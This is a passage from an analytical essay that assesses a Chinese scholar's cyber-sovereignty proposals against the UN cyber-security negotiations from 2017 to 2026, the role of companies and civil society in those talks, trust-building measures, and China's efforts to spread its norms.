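The paper is more conciliatory in places. China accepts "multi-party participation" (多方参与) alongside cooperation between governments, and opposes breaking up the internet. It also says that states should not use sovereignty as a pretext for politicising cyber security or disrupting supply chains, presumably a reference to the American restrictions on Huawei. But unlike Liu and Hao, China does not name any area in which a state should hand over part of its authority.

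### Is political order a safe limit?

Sarah McKune and Shazeda Ahmed, writing in 2018, regard regime security as central to China's internet sovereignty agenda. They fear that the agenda will help make state control of information acceptable internationally. Liu's limit does little to meet this objection. He would leave fewer subjects under each state's sole control, but the one he most clearly reserves for the state is the one on which governments censor their critics.

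One serious reply is that all governments restrict some speech to protect public order. Germany bans Nazi symbols, for example, and many democracies prosecute incitement to violence. But under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, governments may do this only through law and only as far as necessary. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Liu could adopt this test and keep his idea of a reserved core. A state would then have to show why deleting a particular post was necessary. Without a test like this, a state could use "political order" to justify protecting a minister from embarrassment as well as preventing a riot.

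The other reply is that elastic sovereignty would require more of China than of most democracies. A Chinese government that followed it would keep its censors but share authority over technical standards, commercial data and the response to ordinary crime. That would help companies and engineers but do very little for the people McKune and Ahmed are worried about, whose posts are removed.

### Sovereignty on a shared network

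Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, has a more basic objection. In *Hague Keynote* (2020), he argues that states are competing for a sovereignty that does not exist in cyberspace. He thinks this competition drives them towards either separate national networks or a single global sovereign that takes power from all other states and from most users and suppliers.

A message from Nairobi to Jakarta may cross several countries and rest on a server in another. If each country has supreme authority over data on its territory, one government may require the company holding the message to hand it over while another forbids it. A state can enforce its own authority by cutting its network off or, if it is powerful enough, by forcing companies everywhere to follow its rules. China has partly done the first with its firewall, and the United States has come closest to the second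 because so many of the companies are American.

Liu's proposal is a better answer to Mueller than to McKune and Ahmed. Mueller's dilemma depends on sovereignty being exclusive, and Liu gives up exclusivity in most areas. States have divided authority like this at sea for decades, and it has worked reasonably well. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state has sovereignty up to twelve nautical miles from its shore. From there to two hundred miles, it has rights over fish and minerals but cannot stop foreign ships from passing.

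But a core interest can't be measured the way two hundred miles of sea can. China has maritime disputes despite the agreed distances, and it would have many more if each state could decide how far its waters reached. Elastic sovereignty avoids Mueller's two outcomes only if states keep the core small, and each has a reason to enlarge it in a crisis. For the proposal to work, governments would need to agree on a list of reserved subjects, or on someone to settle disputes about them. Either would limit sovereignty more than China has so far been willing to accept.

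### One dialogue on new technologies

Liu's other proposal concerns the rivalry that makes such an agreement difficult. He argues that distrust in cyberspace reflects competition outside it, and he wants a new international dialogue to address the security effects of new technologies in one framework, including those in cyberspace, outer space and artificial intelligence.

Long Kun and Zhu Qichao, who also work at NUDT, have described how rival groups of states promote competing rules for cyberspace. This is their account, not Liu's, but it helps explain why better drafting alone would not end the dispute. A government that sees a rule as an advantage for its rival will look for hidden disadvantages in even a reasonable text.

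The technologies overlap. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used Viasat's KA-SAT satellite, cutting off Ukrainian users and the remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. Diplomats could discuss this as an attack on a space system or as a cyber attack on civilian infrastructure, but if separate forums handle the two subjects, neither may discuss it properly. A wider agenda also lets states trade concessions. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted human rights commitments it did not want in order to obtain recognition of Europe's post-war borders, a high priority for it.

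A dispute on one subject could hold up all the others. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has a broad agenda and decides by consensus, has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. *Governing Cyberspace*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, suggests a more modest course. It assumes that China and the United States will never fully trust each other, and recommends that they look for particular areas of shared interest.

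The 2015 promise on trade secrets gives some support to both approaches. Obama and Xi reached it while their governments were quarrelling over the South China Sea, so they did not need to settle their wider rivalry first. But there was little to protect the agreement once relations grew worse, and by late 2018, during a trade war, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. A broad dialogue might help protect such agreements, provided governments did not delay every small agreement until they had reached a large one.

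## Have the UN negotiations since 2017 borne him out?

UN negotiators failed to agree in June 2017, but by 2025 they had agreed to set up a permanent forum on cyber security. They have added nothing to the eleven norms of 2015. So far Liu looks right that states keep control of rules on military and strategic matters, and right to expect little from trust-building between rivals. The record gives less support to the idea that companies and civil society hinder agreement.

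### From a failed report to a permanent forum

The experts of the fifth GGE could not agree on a passage about how international law applies to cyberspace, particularly whether it should mention self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. Cuba's expert said publicly that the passage would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert, Michele Markoff, complained that some governments seemed to think they could act in cyberspace without limits.

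In 2018, as Marconi and Greco recount in *Regulating Cyberspace* (2025), the United States proposed a sixth GGE, while Russia proposed an OEWG open to every member state. Russian diplomats presented the OEWG as a way to avoid "club agreements", while Western governments feared that sovereignty would dominate the discussion. The General Assembly passed both resolutions that December, the Russian one by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12. Many governments voted for both, and from 2019 two UN bodies discussed nearly the same subject.

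Both groups reached consensus in 2021. Through the OEWG's report, all member states took part in reaffirming what small groups had written. The GGE's experts explained each of the eleven norms and, for the first time, referred to international humanitarian law by name. They added that it applies only in armed conflict, which helped reassure governments that feared legitimising cyber war.

Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, chaired the second OEWG from 2021 to 2025. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) counts 3,210 statements by states over the group's eleven sessions. Delegates agreed on three annual reports and, on 11 July 2025, a final one. They did not settle whether states need new rules or should carry out the existing ones. They discussed two new norms, on access to information technology and on countermeasures, but adopted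 neither, according to *UN Norms*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI.

The main result was the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed without a vote on 1 December 2025. It works in five-year cycles, with a review conference in the fifth year, and decides by consensus.

Delegates spent much of 2026 on procedure. At the organisational session in March, they elected Egriselda López of El Salvador to chair the Mechanism. According to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026), Russia did not oppose her election but objected that the organisers had approved her candidacy beforehand through a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. The session ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead the two thematic groups.

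In July, delegates adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. López confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the one on capacity building, which means helping states acquire the skills and institutions they lack. Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that member states should have elected or expressly approved these leaders. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to the Russian association NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

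The text of Liu's later article "技术变革与网络空间安全治理" (Technological change and the governance of cyberspace security) is not readily available, nor is any comment by him on the GGE or OEWG, so it is unclear whether his view has changed.

### Who may take part

The UN negotiations support Liu's claim that states dominate rule-making on military and strategic matters. Companies and civil society groups can neither vote on such rules there nor regularly win one that the major powers oppose. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes* explains that only member states negotiate and decide in the Global Mechanism. Organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council have a fairly clear route to taking part, but a single government can keep out any other organisation.

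In the first round of applications, governments used this power to block 50 of 92 organisations, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. They did not have to give reasons. Many of the excluded organisations run networks or study attacks on them. López consulted the objecting states, but they did not change their positions. Both sides had blocked organisations before. In 2022 Russia reportedly kept 27 out of the OEWG, and Ukraine five.

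Reluctance to hear from companies was once more widespread. RUSI describes a dinner that a large American technology company held for the GGE's negotiators in 2013. The host made introductory remarks and asked whether anyone wished to speak. Nobody did, and the dinner ended soon afterwards.

Outsiders get some ideas into UN texts. In November 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, whose members included former officials, engineers and executives, proposed that nobody should damage the "public core" of the internet, such as its routing and naming systems. In 2021 the OEWG's members expressed concern about attacks on the infrastructure that keeps the internet generally available. But they took on no new obligation, and RUSI considers the commission's proposals marginal or redundant. EU Cyber Direct describes outside influence on the OEWG as real but invisible, because it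 depended on personal relationships. A company that relies solely on a friendly diplomat for access loses it when that diplomat changes posts.

A better counterexample comes from outside the UN. In February 2023 SpaceX said it had acted to stop Ukraine from using its Starlink satellite service to control drones. A company had set a rule on the military use of a network during a war, and Ukraine, which depended on that network, had little choice but to adapt. Liu's claim therefore holds better for rules that governments negotiate than for the conditions companies attach to their services.

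### Does a wider range of participants prevent agreement?

If outside participants made agreement on military and strategic matters harder, we would expect talks among states alone to succeed more often than talks that included outsiders. The comparison is rough because the talks differed in subject and decision rules.

| Talks | Who decided | Role of outside groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth GGE, 2016–2017 | 25 states | Not in the room | No report |
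| Sixth GGE, 2019–2021 | 25 states | Not in the room | Report |
| First OEWG, 2019–2021 | All member states | Informal consultations | Report |
| Second OEWG, 2021–2025 | All member states | Consultations, subject to objections | Final report, Global Mechanism |
| Paris Call, 2018 | Whoever chose to sign | Full participants | Nine voluntary principles |
| UN cybercrime treaty, 2022–2024 | All member states | Observers | Binding treaty |

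Four of the six GGEs since 2004 produced a report, and both OEWGs did. Companies did not take part in the two GGEs that failed, so their presence cannot explain those failures. The OEWGs included more states and still reached agreement, though people whom Marconi and Greco interviewed found it harder to negotiate in the larger group. The members of the OEWG reached consensus partly by repeating earlier GGE reports and leaving unresolved points to a chair's summary, which no government had to approve.

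RUSI makes a stronger argument for Liu's view. It says that states with advanced cyber capabilities will not discuss such a basic part of their power with outsiders, and that China and Russia are the most resistant to involving companies and civil society. The second OEWG partly supports this, since disagreement over access and the programme of work pushed its early sessions into an informal format. But governments caused this by arguing over whom to admit. RUSI also reports that UN negotiators routinely leave out espionage, and that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations. Excluding companies would not make governments more willing to discuss either subject.

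The mixed talks give conflicting evidence. France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, and more than fifty governments and hundreds of companies and other organisations soon supported its principles on matters such as election interference and the theft of trade secrets. Agreement was easy because those who disagreed could stay away, as China and Russia did. The United States joined only in 2021. The Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting that brings together governments, companies and civil society, is not a test of his view because it takes no decisions.

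The UN cybercrime treaty is harder to reconcile with Liu's claim. Companies and civil society groups attended the formal negotiating sessions, and many urged governments to reject the draft. The General Assembly still adopted it without a vote in December 2024. Crime is a less sensitive subject than war, but the negotiators also had a different decision rule. If consensus failed, they could decide by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block the text. Iran forced votes on several human rights provisions in August 2024 and lost them.

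The Global Mechanism has no such alternative to consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned after the March session that progress could slow if members treated consensus as unanimity. On this evidence, a single state's power to block a decision is at least as great an obstacle as the presence of outsiders.

### Trust and the contact directory

A global directory of national contact points is the most practical trust-building measure from the UN talks. Each participating government can name a diplomat and a technical specialist for others to contact in an emergency. The directory opened in May 2024, and UN staff send test messages to check that the contacts answer. If a cyberattack on a hospital in one country comes through servers in another, the first government can ask the second for help before deciding whether the second was responsible.

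Liu's pessimism would be weakened if two rivals had used the directory to stop an incident from escalating. There is no well-documented example, though governments might keep one secret. Dominioni and Persi Paoli regard the directory as a particularly significant outcome of the OEWG. EU Cyber Direct, writing after the July 2026 plenary, still lists making it a working crisis channel as one of the Mechanism's tasks.

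The United States and Russia have used an older channel, the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres, through which they agreed in 2013 to exchange warnings about cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. By then WikiLeaks had published emails that Russian hackers had stolen from the Democrats. Using the channel did nothing to reduce the distrust between the two governments.

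RUSI calls the UN's measures largely symbolic, because most of the states that exchange information are not potential enemies. It also gives two reasons for the lack of progress that do not depend on rivalry. The first is that armies built trust by announcing large troop movements in advance, whereas a cyber operation usually works only if nobody expects it. The second is that the Cuban missile crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into serious negotiations, but no cyber attack has had a similar effect. The Cold War is a difficulty for Liu's argument, since two bitter rivals built some trust over their most dangerous weapons. If progress has stalled because states are not frightened enough, a sufficiently alarming attack could make rivals take such measures seriously without ending their rivalry.

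Fan Yang, a legal scholar at Xiamen University who advises the Chinese government on UN negotiations, puts more weight on misunderstanding than Liu does. Yang argues in *The Impact of Stereotyping on International Cyber Norm‑making* that governments sort one another into opposing camps, such as supporters of a free internet and supporters of a fragmented one, and that these labels distort how they read each other's proposals. This view leaves more room for dialogue, because explanation can correct a misunderstanding but not a conflict of interest. Some of the labels are fair, however, as China's firewall shows.

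Better understanding at the UN has not stopped hostile operations. Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025), in *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda*, point out that in the same month as the OEWG's final report, NATO condemned Russian cyber attacks on its members and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's military intelligence agency. Singapore, whose ambassador had just chaired four years of talks, was dealing with an attack by a group linked to China. Rivalry limits what governments will promise each other, but Russia and the West still agreed on a permanent forum while fighting continued in Ukraine.

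### The spread of Chinese norms

A government can also try to win support for its norms outside the UN, among states that already trust it or need its money. In *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, Chen and Gao (2024) examine how China does this. They draw on official documents and other material from 2010 to 2023, and on interviews with Chinese officials and scholars in July 2023.

They find that China promotes three values. Cyber sovereignty is the oldest and best known. Multilateralism, in the Chinese sense, means that governments should lead and the UN should play the central role. The newest is a balance between security and development, under which states should not use security as an excuse to hold back another country's economy or technology. This third value gives China an answer to American restrictions on its companies and appeals to countries that worry more about getting online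 than about espionage.

China often seeks common positions among small groups of sympathetic states before taking them to the UN. It has done this in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, founded by China, Russia and four Central Asian states, and in the BRICS group of emerging economies. The 2011 code of conduct followed this route. China has also created its own forums. It began hosting the World Internet Conference in 2014 and turned it into an international organisation in 2022. A year later the organisation had 110 members from 23 countries and regions.

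China's other instrument is money. Chen and Gao cite an estimate that China has worked in about 80 countries and invested $79 billion under the Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital projects abroad. Changing supplier is expensive for a country that has built its network with Huawei's equipment, so that country is more likely to adopt the technical standards Huawei prefers.

Chinese companies send many proposals to the International Telecommunication Union, but some are of low quality and the number accepted has not risen to match. An official at China's industry ministry told the researchers that China was still learning the organisation's rules. Chen and Gao conclude that promoting norms has not automatically led other countries to adopt them, and that China's ambition and ability to remake global cyber governance remain limited.

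They also find little evidence that China punishes countries for rejecting its norms. In Liu's terms, China relies more on common interest than on coercion. It is harder to tell how much China persuades other governments, because the study concentrates on what China does rather than on how those governments decide. The members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation already shared much of China's view of sovereignty, so their support is weak evidence of persuasion. Buying a cheap Huawei network also doesn't mean that a government accepts Chinese ideas about censorship.

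European governments started further from China's position, so a change in their views would be stronger evidence. Gao (2022) argues in *An attractive alternative* that the European Union may become more receptive to Chinese cyber norms because it too now wants "digital sovereignty". Gao acknowledges that the EU's idea of digital sovereignty differs fundamentally from China's. The EU wants to protect its market from technology giants, including Chinese ones.

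Europeans also had their own reasons for moving in this direction. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Liu makes a similar complaint about companies and intelligence agencies, but an Austrian privacy campaigner, Max Schrems, started the case, and Chinese diplomacy played no part in it. Europe's dependence on powerful foreign companies explains its interest in sovereignty better than Chinese persuasion does. That fits Liu's emphasis on power, although the power here is largely commercial and much of it is American.
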